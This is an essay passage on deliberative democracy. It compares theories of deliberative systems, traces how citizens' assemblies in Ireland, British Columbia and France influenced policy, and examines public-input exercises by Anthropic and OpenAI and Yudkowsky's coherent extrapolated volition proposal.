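Owen and Smith's alternative starts with the citizen. People take a deliberative stance when they relate to others as equals and exchange reasons with them as if trying to reach a shared practical judgment. They can do this in a parliament or at a bus stop, and no decision has to follow. The rest of the system, such as newspapers, parties and experts, counts as a set of supports for deliberation, not as deliberation itself. Owen and Smith would judge these supports by whether they help or hinder people in taking the stance, and by how equally they help them.

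This makes it much less tempting to redescribe an insult as a contribution. But Owen and Smith acknowledge a weakness that Dennis Thompson pointed out. Citizens in one country might be excellent deliberators whom the government ignores, while those in another deliberate less but influence their government more. Judged by the stance alone, the first country would rank higher. Owen and Smith reply that a full account must also connect civic deliberation to the places where people hold decision-making power, which brings back much of the systemic theorists' interest in transmission. Mendonça and colleagues report that Dryzek finds the idea of a stance promising but too individualistic.

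Cristina Lafont's book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) gives a more exact account of what citizens lose when others decide for them. Lafont objects to any arrangement that requires citizens to defer blindly. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, she explains the objection using lottocracy, or rule by randomly selected citizens. Under such a system, successive groups make nearly all the laws, everyone has the same chance of selection, and no group dominates. But the remaining citizens will be alienated from the laws, even good ones, if they cannot tell whether the laws rest on reasons they could reasonably accept.

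Deference to such a group can still be blind, even though its members resemble the public and have studied the question. Months of study change what the members think, so their resemblance to the public at the start is weak evidence that the public would accept their conclusion. People would need to see the group's reasons to find out whether they accept it.

Lafont gives political parties the job of turning specialist knowledge into programmes that citizens can compare, so that not everyone has to study everything. In a pandemic, doctors and economists can explain the choices, but the public has to decide which risks to accept. Citizens also need to examine the means, because the most efficient way to reach a shared goal may violate someone's rights. Tracking people's phones, for example, might cut infections more than any alternative, but citizens should still be able to reject it.

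This makes her standard easier to meet than Owen and Smith's first premise, read literally. Citizens who did not take part in a debate can still find its reasons, test them against their own and help to reopen the question. A system may not ask them to obey without that chance. Goodin's sequence might meet this standard if the parliamentary debate and the campaign really put the reasons before voters, but it would fail if they only appeared to do so.

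Lafont also thinks deliberation can win over people who had not been involved in a conflict. Her example is the rise in white Americans' support for Black Lives Matter after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. The example is weaker than it looked at the time, because Pew found that support among white adults fell from 60 per cent in June 2020 to 45 per cent in September. Some people may have changed their minds again after hearing the other side, but such a large drop in three months suggests that some of the June support was not yet the considered opinion that Lafont thinks should guide decisions.

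### Stretching the concept, or replacing it

Goodin's chapter *If Deliberation is Everything, Maybe it's Nothing* (2018) describes a loosening of the concept of deliberation like the one Hejny and Andersen traced. The concept went from a cooperative search for consensus to something closer to quarrelsome bargaining among people who are neither very free nor very equal. Theorists stretched it to make it more deliberative, more democratic or more realistic. Despite the title, Goodin thinks a system can achieve all three, some in one place and some in another.

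That answers the charge that the aims conflict, but it doesn't settle what counts as deliberation in any given place. In *Deliberative Networks*, Knops worries that the systems account covers so much that it blurs the line between deliberation and other activities and weakens the theory's power to criticise. Knops proposes studying networks instead. Owen and Smith's stance is better here because it lets a theorist admit that bargaining is useful without calling it deliberation.

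Mendonça and colleagues would give up the word "system". They think it encourages theorists to assign each forum a fixed function in advance and to treat conflict as a malfunction. In a deliberative ecology, participants and forums shape one another, and what each contributes depends on its relations at the time. On this view, deliberation is a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for a drug that can cure or poison depending on the dose. More deliberation is not always better, as the mining hearings show.

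The proposal also changes how researchers look at time and conflict. Fishing communities may organise their lives by tides and seasons while officials work to deadlines, so whoever sets the pace of a debate has power over who can join it. An apparent breakdown may also create new possibilities. Mendonça and colleagues cite the *quilombos*, communities founded in Brazil by people who had escaped slavery, where extreme vulnerability became a starting point for resistance and new ways of living together.

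These changes improve the description, but it is less clear that an ecology avoids the problems of a system. The authors still judge ecologies by whether they promote equality and inclusion in the long run, so they too must decide when a harmful act was worth its effects. The claim that an act may lead somewhere better is as hard to refute as the claim that it serves a function. Mansbridge and colleagues could also accept much of the proposal, since they never claimed that a forum's role was permanent.

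Hammond, Owen and Smith all care most about how citizens are disposed to treat claims and power, and none of them thinks well-designed institutions can replace those dispositions. They agree on this even though Hammond's idea of deliberative democracy as a political culture seems nearly the opposite of Owen and Smith's, since it does not depend on citizens holding model discussions.

Mendonça and colleagues' most practical criticism is of how researchers measure transmission between forums. Researchers often search one forum's records for an argument made in another and count a match as success. But arguments change as they move between forums, so a parliament may repeat a campaign's words while losing its point, or adopt the point in words the search would miss.

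## Whether forums influence one another in practice

One way around this problem is to follow a single proposal from the people who made it to the people it affected, and look at what happened to the reasons for it at each stage. Ireland is the best place to try this because it has several times sent proposals through a randomly selected assembly, then a parliamentary committee, then a referendum. Two of these processes had opposite outcomes.

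### Ireland's abortion referendum

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and made abortion illegal in nearly all cases. In October 2012 Savita Halappanavar died of sepsis in a Galway hospital after staff refused her a termination during a miscarriage. Her death drew many people into the campaign for repeal, but party leaders were wary of the issue. In 2016 parliament referred it to a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy.

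Over five weekends the members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and listened to recordings of women describing their experiences. In April 2017 they voted by secret ballot. Eighty-seven per cent opposed keeping the amendment in full, and 57 per cent wanted to replace it with a clause allowing parliament to make law on abortion. Sixty-four per cent thought abortion should be lawful for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. Most politicians had not expected them to go that far.

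A committee of 21 members of parliament then took its own evidence for about three months. It rejected abortion for serious but non-fatal conditions of the foetus, which 80 per cent of the assembly had supported. But it accepted abortion on request up to twelve weeks, because a law that made an exception only for rape would force women to prove they had been raped, and because many women were already taking pills bought online. In January 2018 Micheál Martin, the leader of Fianna Fáil, surprised much of his party by supporting repeal and said the evidence had persuaded him. The committee's treatment of the assembly was close to the loose coupling that Mansbridge and colleagues recommend.

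The committee wanted to delete the amendment without replacing it. The government preferred to replace it with a clause allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law, which was closer to the assembly's proposal. Voters approved the government's version on 25 May 2018 by 66.4 per cent to 33.6 per cent.

The assembly's influence on those voters is harder to judge. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters said they had not changed their minds on abortion in the previous five years, and many had heard Halappanavar's story long before the assembly met. The assembly probably had less effect on the result than on politicians, whom it helped persuade to hold a referendum and to offer a broader reform than they would have dared to propose themselves.

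Even in the most successful case, implementation fell short of the decision. The government added a compulsory three-day wait, which the assembly had not asked for. In 2023 an official review by the barrister Marie O'Shea found that only 11 of the country's 19 maternity hospitals were providing full abortion services.

### The family and care amendments

An article of Ireland's 1937 constitution says that a woman supports the state "by her life within the home", and that mothers should not have to neglect their duties there to go out to work. A second assembly of 99 citizens considered this article as part of its work on gender equality. Chaired by Catherine Day, a former head of the European Commission's civil service, it first met in January 2020, moved online during the pandemic and voted in April 2021.

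A parliamentary committee again took up the recommendations and drafted constitutional wording that kept the assembly's main ideas, including a duty on the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care inside and outside the home. The sequence had worked about as well as the first one until December 2023, when the government published its own wording.

| Question | What the assembly recommended | What the government put to voters |
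|---|---|---|
| What must the state do about care? | Take reasonable measures to support it | "Strive" to support it |
| Whose care counts? | Care in the home and the wider community | Care that family members give one another |
| What is a family? | Protection should not be limited to families based on marriage | A family may rest on marriage or "other durable relationships" |
| Should the constitution mention gender equality? | Yes, explicitly | No new clause |

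Officials had worried that a stronger duty might lead courts to order public spending. This concern deserved debate, but the government skipped the usual scrutiny of draft bills and got both amendments through parliament in January 2024. Nearly every party supported them. On 8 March, 67.7 per cent of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9 per cent rejected the care amendment.

People voted No for conflicting reasons. Disability campaigners, among them Senator Tom Clonan, who cares for a disabled son, objected that "strive" promised families nothing they could enforce. Some lawyers said nobody knew what a durable relationship was, and other voters wanted to keep the recognition of mothers. The rewording doesn't explain the whole defeat, and we can't know whether the assembly's own text would have passed. But the assembly's reasons clearly got no further than the committee, and the government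 then failed to give voters convincing reasons of its own.

Timing may have mattered too. The abortion referendum came thirteen months after the assembly's vote, while the care referendum took almost three years. The abortion case is also not typical of Irish assemblies. Governments did very little with the same 99 citizens' recommendations on fixed-term parliaments and on how to run referendums.

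### British Columbia and France

The proposal from British Columbia's citizens' assembly narrowly failed in a referendum. In 2001, one party won 77 of the province's 79 seats with 58 per cent of the vote. In 2004, the government asked 160 citizens, nearly all chosen as one man and one woman from each district, to review the electoral system. They voted 146 to 7 for a system in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. In the 2005 referendum, 57.7 per cent of voters supported the change, but the government had required 60 per cent.

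Fred Cutler and colleagues surveyed voters during that campaign. People who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, partly because they saw its members as ordinary people like themselves. That is a kind of influence, but it worked more through trust in the assembly than through the assembly's reasons, and Lafont would worry that these voters were deferring blindly. The influence also didn't last, and when the province voted on the same system again in 2009, only 39 per cent supported it.

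President Emmanuel Macron made a stronger promise to France's climate convention, telling its 150 randomly selected members that he would pass their proposals on "without a filter", to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. In June 2020 they produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and ministers and parliament weakened many others before the climate law of August 2021. A constitutional amendment on climate protection failed because the two houses of parliament could not agree on which verb to use in its wording.

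The members met again in early 2021 to grade the government's response to their proposals, and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. The convention clearly influenced the law. But the president alone decided what "without a filter" meant, and the members could only complain in public when he changed his mind.

### What the comparative research adds

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often transmission works. In 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a collection of nearly 300 deliberative processes, with information on what happened afterwards for only 55 of them. In 76 per cent of those 55, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11 per cent they had carried out none. Organisers may be quicker to report a success than a failure, so the usual success rate could be lower. The 42 known successes make up only about 15 per cent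 of the whole collection.

A high adoption rate can also overstate a forum's influence. In "Cherry-Picking Participation" (2018), Joan Font, Graham Smith and two colleagues traced 571 proposals from local participation in Spain. Municipalities were more likely to carry out a proposal if it was inexpensive, had support inside the town hall and did not challenge existing policy. An authority that adopts nine out of ten recommendations may have learned nothing if it already wanted those nine. It is better evidence of influence when an authority adopts an expensive or unwelcome proposal, as Irish politicians did with abortion on request.

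Much less is known about whether mini-publics influence people who don't take part. In their systematic review, "Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy", Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet found 60 relevant studies from 1999 to 2018. They looked for lasting effects on participants and for effects on everyone else, and judged the evidence for most of these effects tentative because there was so little of it.

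Forums may have little effect on the wider public partly because most people never see their reasons, as happened with Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review. In 2010 its panel considered a measure to lengthen prison sentences, and 21 of the 24 members opposed it. John Gastil and colleagues found in an experiment that reading the panel's statement made voters less likely to support the measure. Yet the measure passed with 57 per cent of the vote. Fewer than half of voters had heard of the review, although the state had mailed the panel's statement to all of them.

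Transmission to legislators may be easier, because there are fewer of them to reach. *Coupling citizens and elites in deliberative systems* (Hendriks, 2015) examines a case in New South Wales, where a parliamentary committee inquiring into energy in 2012 commissioned two citizens' juries, one in Sydney and one in the country town of Tamworth. The 54 members met four or five times over ten weeks and wrote two reports, which the committee considered when it drafted its own. Hendriks gives much of the credit to the committee's chair, who started the process, kept colleagues informed and encouraged them to talk to the jurors. She concludes that the link strengthened both the committee and the juries. This is one case with an unusually keen chair, and the study followed the jurors' ideas only as far as the committee, so it does not show that they changed energy policy.

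"Message Received?" (2016), which Hendriks later wrote with John Boswell and Selen Ercan, distinguishes three mechanisms of transmission. Institutional mechanisms are regular channels such as committees and elections, and innovative mechanisms are new designs such as a jury attached to a committee. Discursive mechanisms are the stories and ways of framing an issue that people pick up from each other. All three operated in Ireland in 2018, when Halappanavar's story spread through discursive mechanisms and the assembly's recommendations through the other two. In 2024 the official channels were just as complete, but the public had no comparable story about care, which may partly explain why so few people followed the question from the assembly to the vote.

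Boswell's *Deliberating downstream*, which examines what happens after a decision, suggests that even these studies stop too early. It discusses a reform of Greek universities that passed with the largest majority since the country returned to democracy in 1974. University executives and professors then used the vagueness of the law to keep much of the old system. Dutch politicians agreed on a "transition" to a greener economy, but the companies best placed to interpret the word made sure it meant very little.

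*Deliberating downstream* also proposes deliberation at this stage. In a scrutiny forum, officials would have to justify how they interpreted a decision, and civil society groups could trigger a review if they suspected bias. A "feedback funnel" would collect the experiences of people who use the service. In Ireland, O'Shea's review did some of this four years after the service began, by asking women and doctors how the abortion law operated in practice.

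### Anthropic's public constitution

Companies that build AI models have also begun to ask the public how the models should behave. One can trace the results in the same way, from the participants to the company, its written rules, and the model people use. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) explains that collective control depends on who takes part at which stage, which decisions are open to their input, and how that input turns into influence, as well as on whether the model ends up reflecting people's values.

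In 2023 the AI company Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to consult about 1,000 American adults. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a set of principles that a grading model uses to choose between possible answers. Anthropic's employees had written the existing one. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how participants used a website called Polis to vote on short statements and add their own, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the organisers kept the statements that won enough agreement in both.

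The organisers wanted a sample that represented American adults by age, gender, income and region, but they admitted only people who said they had recently talked and read about generative AI. Participants in pilots without this filter had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the research paper on the project, says organisers must define which public they are consulting to avoid assuming that its values are universal.

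Anthropic calls this online deliberation, but participants could not reply to one another, so it was closer to a poll. The method also excluded the hardest questions. The two groups disagreed about a statement that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare, so the organisers left both out. A citizens' assembly would have discussed that disagreement at length.

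Anthropic was unusually open about its own role in the result. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria the two organisations had agreed on. The organisers then removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and reworded the rest to suit the training method. The final document overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by about half, but put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

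Anthropic then trained two small research models, one on each constitution. They did equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions Anthropic tested, especially disability and physical appearance.

One idea from the exercise reached a commercial product. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) says the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, and credits this research. Many consultations have no such traceable effect. But Font and colleagues would expect an authority to pick this kind of proposal, since it cost little and fit what the company already wanted. Anthropic could also have declined it without explaining why to the participants.

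The company developed its next constitution differently. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out at length the values Anthropic intends the model to have. They thanked colleagues and external reviewers for their contributions and listed several Claude models among the authors. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, objects that the document leaves Anthropic to decide, and that such a thorough text can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, said that the constitution seems to invite public review, but that it was too early to tell whether reviewers would have any real authority to amend it.

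Anthropic has also consulted far more people by a different method. It asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The respondents were customers rather than a sample of the public. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, uses their answers to illustrate what people hope to gain from AI, but does not use them to explain any change in the rules.

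### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments in consulting the public about AI's behaviour, offering ten grants of $100,000 in 2023 through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme involved ten teams across twelve countries. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes several of the projects. In one, participants read a briefing, discussed AI policy online and ranked one another's statements. A language model drafted policies from the statements that divided people least, experts refined the drafts, and the participants gave reasons for and against them before a final vote. Another team built a chatroom in which an AI moderator asked focus groups questions and proposed policies from their answers. Some projects had a model predict how participants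 would judge options they had never seen.

The first of these designs was closer to deliberation than Anthropic's. But OpenAI had said at the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, and the teams produced prototypes rather than rules. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, finds clear evidence that the big AI companies have explored democratic methods of this kind, but concludes that they do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

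OpenAI's later work concerned the Model Spec, its public document describing how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said the company wanted to consider much broader public input in future. In August 2025, *Collective alignment* reported a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. All participants had to be able to read English.

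Participants didn't see the Model Spec. OpenAI had another model rank the same answers by applying the document, then compared its rankings with theirs. They agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random choices would have agreed 50 per cent of the time. OpenAI also warns that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the text of the Spec.

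The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A reasoning model found patterns in the rankings and suggested new wording, and a researcher separately read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed that participants cared how a model responded to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this reason, so it was lost between forums.

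OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected proposals on custom political content and erotica because of the risks. Internal reviewers made these decisions and were less willing to change the Spec's higher-priority rules. OpenAI lists as one of the study's limitations that nobody asked the participants afterwards whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

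In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset that pairs contested prompts with the values behind people's preferences, so that others can examine why a crowd preferred an answer as well as which one it preferred. This improves transmission in one respect, because the dataset passes on reasons along with votes. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company may propose a change, a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text, and outside feedback has led to many changes since 2024. But outsiders still cannot put a proposal to a vote or appeal against a refusal.

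### Who could object

Irish voters rejected their government's wording, and French voters could hold Macron's record against him at the next election. Participants in the AI exercises could not make either company answer a particular objection. They could only stop using the product or complain publicly, though a regulator might step in if a model broke the law.

Anthropic has an unusual Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board. This may restrain the company, but the public does not choose the trustees. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that the company's filing left "wiggle room" in its promise to put humanity's benefit first. Boswell uses almost the same phrase, "wriggle room", about how laws are carried out.

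*Living constitutions* (2026) argues that companies design their models to be deployable everywhere, which in practice makes them "fully accountable nowhere". It proposes that countries building their own models should write constitutions for them in repeated rounds of public drafting, testing and criticism. A public mandate would make it clearer whom citizens could blame, but officials could still depart from what the public had written, as Ireland's care amendment showed. The procedure would therefore also need a rule about who may alter the text between rounds.

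### The charge of democracy-washing

Some critics call exercises like these "democracy-washing", meaning that a company stages public participation to make its power look democratic without giving any of it up. Lazar and Manuali mention the charge because technology companies paid for many of the projects they studied, but they set it aside and judge the projects on their merits. They conclude that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions and could do more good in the informal public sphere.

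The companies have a reasonable case. Anthropic published the judgement calls it made and said it hoped others would learn from its failures as well as its successes. OpenAI argues that a model cannot work out which trade-offs to make between values through intelligence alone, so people need a public document they can read and criticise. It also gives a reason for not simply following its survey. Someone who ranks one politically tailored message may see nothing wrong with it, but the same permission could let a campaign send millions. Participants considered each answer separately and had no chance to weigh that risk.

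This is a good argument against treating the survey as a vote, but a weaker one for leaving the decision with the company. Participants could have weighed the risk if someone had explained it to them and given them time. The Irish assembly considered medical and legal questions at least as difficult. OpenAI partly concedes this when it says that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert advice.

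Whether the companies are washing anything depends partly on their motives, which outsiders can't observe, but their actions are easier to check. Both companies reported what they left out as well as what they used, which is evidence against the crudest form of the charge. But they also chose the participants, the questions and the method of turning answers into rules, and then decided what to adopt. The public record contains no case of either company accepting a change that it had opposed and that went against its interests. "Consultation" would be a fair description of the exercises, but "democratic" implies that participants had more influence than this.

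The same charge could be made against governments, and Macron's convention is an obvious example. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, notes that people have long criticised public participation for having no traceable effect. He suggests using AI to track what happens to each recommendation and having independent auditors check the results. He also warns that automated summaries tend to drop unusual views. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may put them in a general category or omit them. Showing participants how the software had classified their comments would let them correct it. Weinberg calls Anthropic's experiment and the Collective Intelligence Project's related work "promising but still nascent".

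Others would have the process run independently of the companies. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, interviewed Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, about using such assemblies for AI. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes one that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would stop a company from choosing the questions or quietly dropping the hard ones. But no parliament would be obliged to respond to such an assembly, and the French convention struggled to get its proposals adopted even with a president's promise behind it.

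## Proposals to compute AI values by one procedure

The assembly of people Landemore proposes would need months to reach a view and would then have to get someone to adopt it. Some AI researchers would have a machine do much of the thinking instead. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) set out as a goal for a future AI far more capable than any human. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people could think much better than they do now, and would act on the answer.

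Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision and says Fred's volition is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

Answering most questions requires learning more than one missing fact. Suppose someone asks Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, how to design an AI. He would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer might depend on how that education went. But he already has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips. The AI would therefore model Fred's mind and predict what answer those wishes would lead him to.

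### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky describes CEV as what humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Knowing more covers cases like the diamond example, and thinking faster covers conclusions people would reach with another week or a better brain to work on a problem.

Becoming more like the people we wish we were is harder to define. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts others. The model of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and has made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

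In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), growing up together means that the AI also predicts how people would influence one another, instead of modelling each person in isolation. Owen and Smith think that people who reason together find reasons none of them had before. CEV partly answers them, because it would predict the conversation as well as collect what each person already thinks. It is unclear whether a machine could predict such a conversation without in effect holding it. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody could predict social interaction in detail, and would settle for the broad results that are predictable.

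A very detailed prediction also creates a moral problem, because the simulated people might be conscious. Yudkowsky would forbid conscious simulations and accept a less accurate result. The AI might, for example, be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree on something, without knowing what any particular person would say. But he admits that the restriction could bias the answers, especially about which simulations are conscious.

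### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far the AI should trust a prediction about what someone would want:

- Spread is unpredictability. If the AI can say only that you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone who would refuse a banana if they had one, and complain if they didn't, has a muddled volition.
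- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation. At a medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions. It depends on how many people hold a wish and how strongly they hold it, so a clear, strong preference among 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Spread, muddle and distance weaken a wish to make something happen more than a wish to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason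 to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Where people's wishes diverge, the AI should leave their options open. Yudkowsky's later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, supposes that nearly everyone wants to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips but that people disagree about the best pizza topping. The AI should then prevent the paperclips and let people choose their own pizza. If people did not agree even about the paperclips, Yudkowsky would suspect a fault in the method. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

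### Factory farming, step by step

Yudkowsky does not work through a disputed question from start to finish, but he discusses the treatment of animals in both texts. One can apply his rules to whether factory farming should continue, with some invented details:

1. The programmers choose whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky would include all living humans and no animals. People could still decide to protect animals, he argues, whereas including animals from the start would commit everyone to a decision they might later regret.
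2. The AI predicts how each person would change. Take a man who eats bacon every day and believes that pigs feel very little. The AI predicts what he would think if he knew the facts about pigs, had considered the arguments, and could see how much his belief owes to his liking for bacon. It also predicts how he and other people would change one another's minds.
3. It measures how firm the result is. The man might oppose factory farming in most versions of the prediction but not in all of them, which is spread. If he would be horrified by the farms and just as indignant at losing his bacon, his volition is muddled. If one visit to a farm would change his mind, the distance is short.
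4. It combines everyone's wishes. Suppose that out of every 100 people, 60 mildly favour keeping the farms, 10 strongly oppose them and 30 don't care. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if a mild wish counted as 1 and a strong one as 9, the opponents would win by 90 to 60.
5. It acts on what people agree about. It might close the farms but leave people to choose between beans and meat grown without animals.
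6. The extrapolated people may change the procedure itself. They could, for instance, decide to include chimpanzees in the next round.

Closing the farms rules out only a small part of what the future could contain, so under Yudkowsky's rules it needs less agreement than putting everyone on the same diet. He expects a result like this because, as he says in the Arbital article, few people would gain much from hurting animals once such a capable AI could give them alternatives. He concludes that even a small group that cared strongly should be able to prevent the harm.

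But the fourth step depends heavily on the weights. If a strong wish counted as 5 instead of 9, the farms would survive by 60 to 50. People have no agreed scale for comparing the strength of one person's wishes with another's, so whoever chose the scale might decide the outcome.

Thomas Cederborg pointed out that a rule that favours strong minorities, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, can also favour cruel ones. In this model, delegates bargain over a decision, and in its original form each has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that their suffering would be 100 times as bad for the others as a good future would be good. If the bargaining fails, the others have a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, for an average of −0.01. This is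 slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1 per cent could demand nearly everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added in 2023, saying that anyone who could not reliably see the problem was not smart enough to implement CEV.

### The safeguards

Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) an "initial dynamic", a first procedure meant mainly to find out what people would want to replace it with. The replacement could be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, or no AI at all. The programmers would therefore not have to get everything right the first time, but the first procedure would have to work well enough to answer the very hard question of what people would want in its place.

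He also doesn't have the AI simply give each person what that person would want, because the procedure could not then be rewritten. Separate individual volitions could not change the rules for how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent, whereas a collective procedure could later be changed into an individual one. For similar reasons he leaves out a bill of rights. He says that if he wrote down ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong, though he expects people to add a bill of rights later.

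Within days of drafting the essay, Yudkowsky also began to doubt his rules about coherence. If every change needed very wide agreement, people might never be able to replace the rule that required it. He kept the passage in the essay to show that he was still working on the problem.

The programmers might also want to check the result before they let the AI act on it. Yudkowsky suggests a "last judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would examine the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no. This check could catch a programming mistake that could otherwise be fatal, but a judge today who could veto anything shocking could also block moral progress. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000, for example, might have vetoed it because of interracial marriage. Yudkowsky left the question of whether the judge was necessary to later theory.

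He would let the programmers stop the AI but not adjust its answer. If they could keep stopping and restarting it until they liked the result, however, they would in effect be choosing the answer themselves. He therefore suggests limiting them to about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), compared with 4 bits for choosing among sixteen.

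The Arbital article adds a check in case most people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation and would, for example, vote to let themselves own artificial people as slaves. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and, separately, the wishes of the people who had contributed to the project. It would then use the contributors' extrapolated wishes to decide whether to accept the general result. If the result was rejected, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore others' welfare if it had the power to. It would check the new result in the same way, and shut down if that was rejected too.

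This might prevent a terrible outcome, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. Yudkowsky replies that fairness does not require people to run a machine they would regret building. That is reasonable, though it weakens his claim that the programmers deserve no more say than anyone else.

Yudkowsky does not recommend CEV for anyone's first advanced AI, even with these safeguards. He would start with an AI that carries out limited tasks and treat CEV as something people could agree in advance to attempt later.

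### The case for computing the answer

Supporters of CEV value it partly because it does not depend on any faction's present opinions. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building an AI and sincerely fear making a mistake. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist building the same AI. They could not tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would refuse. They could advise him to ask what he would want if he knew more, and to include the rest of the world in case he was badly mistaken. Yudkowsky thinks he should take the same advice.

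The Arbital article compares people who disagree about values to two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but can agree on an experiment to measure it. Yudkowsky admits in the article that it is easier to agree on a method before anyone has seen the result. It is also less clear that people who disagree about values are trying to measure the same thing.

Supporters also argue that wealth and status would not give anyone more influence. The villagers near the Brazilian mine could attend only a few hearings, while the company's lawyers attended them all. Under CEV, the villagers' wishes would count whether or not they could get to a hearing, speak well or afford a lawyer. However, a reader commenting on the Arbital article points out that counting every living person equally is a disputed choice. A rich person might want people to count according to their present influence,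 and someone else might want to include the dead. Equal weight would also sharply reduce the influence of the investors, researchers and officials whose cooperation the project needs.

The last argument is that centuries of real debate would use a lot of resources, and a war or a seizure of power could end them early. People might also change in ways they would not have approved of beforehand. Yudkowsky mentions a civilisation that tries to modify its members' brains and accidentally leaves everyone in permanent bliss. He would therefore have an AI predict only the changes that come from learning facts, considering arguments and understanding oneself better, rather than simply what people will think in a thousand years.

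Some participants in online discussions of AI alignment doubt that a managed long reflection would really be an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). An AI would have to protect the debate from disasters and bad influences, and someone might then fairly complain that people who hate arguing on social media have too little influence. If the AI corrected every such unfairness, the sceptics say, the long reflection would just be CEV acted out by humans. If it did not, the unfairness might decide humanity's future. They add that an AI that knew which influences to block might know enough to calculate the answer directly.

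This is a good objection to a reflection that an AI manages in detail. But people might also correct unfairness themselves, as they do when they change the rules for elections or broadcasting. They would then decide what counts as fair through meta-deliberation, and nobody would have to know the answer in advance. The objection still applies to any unfairness they fail to notice.

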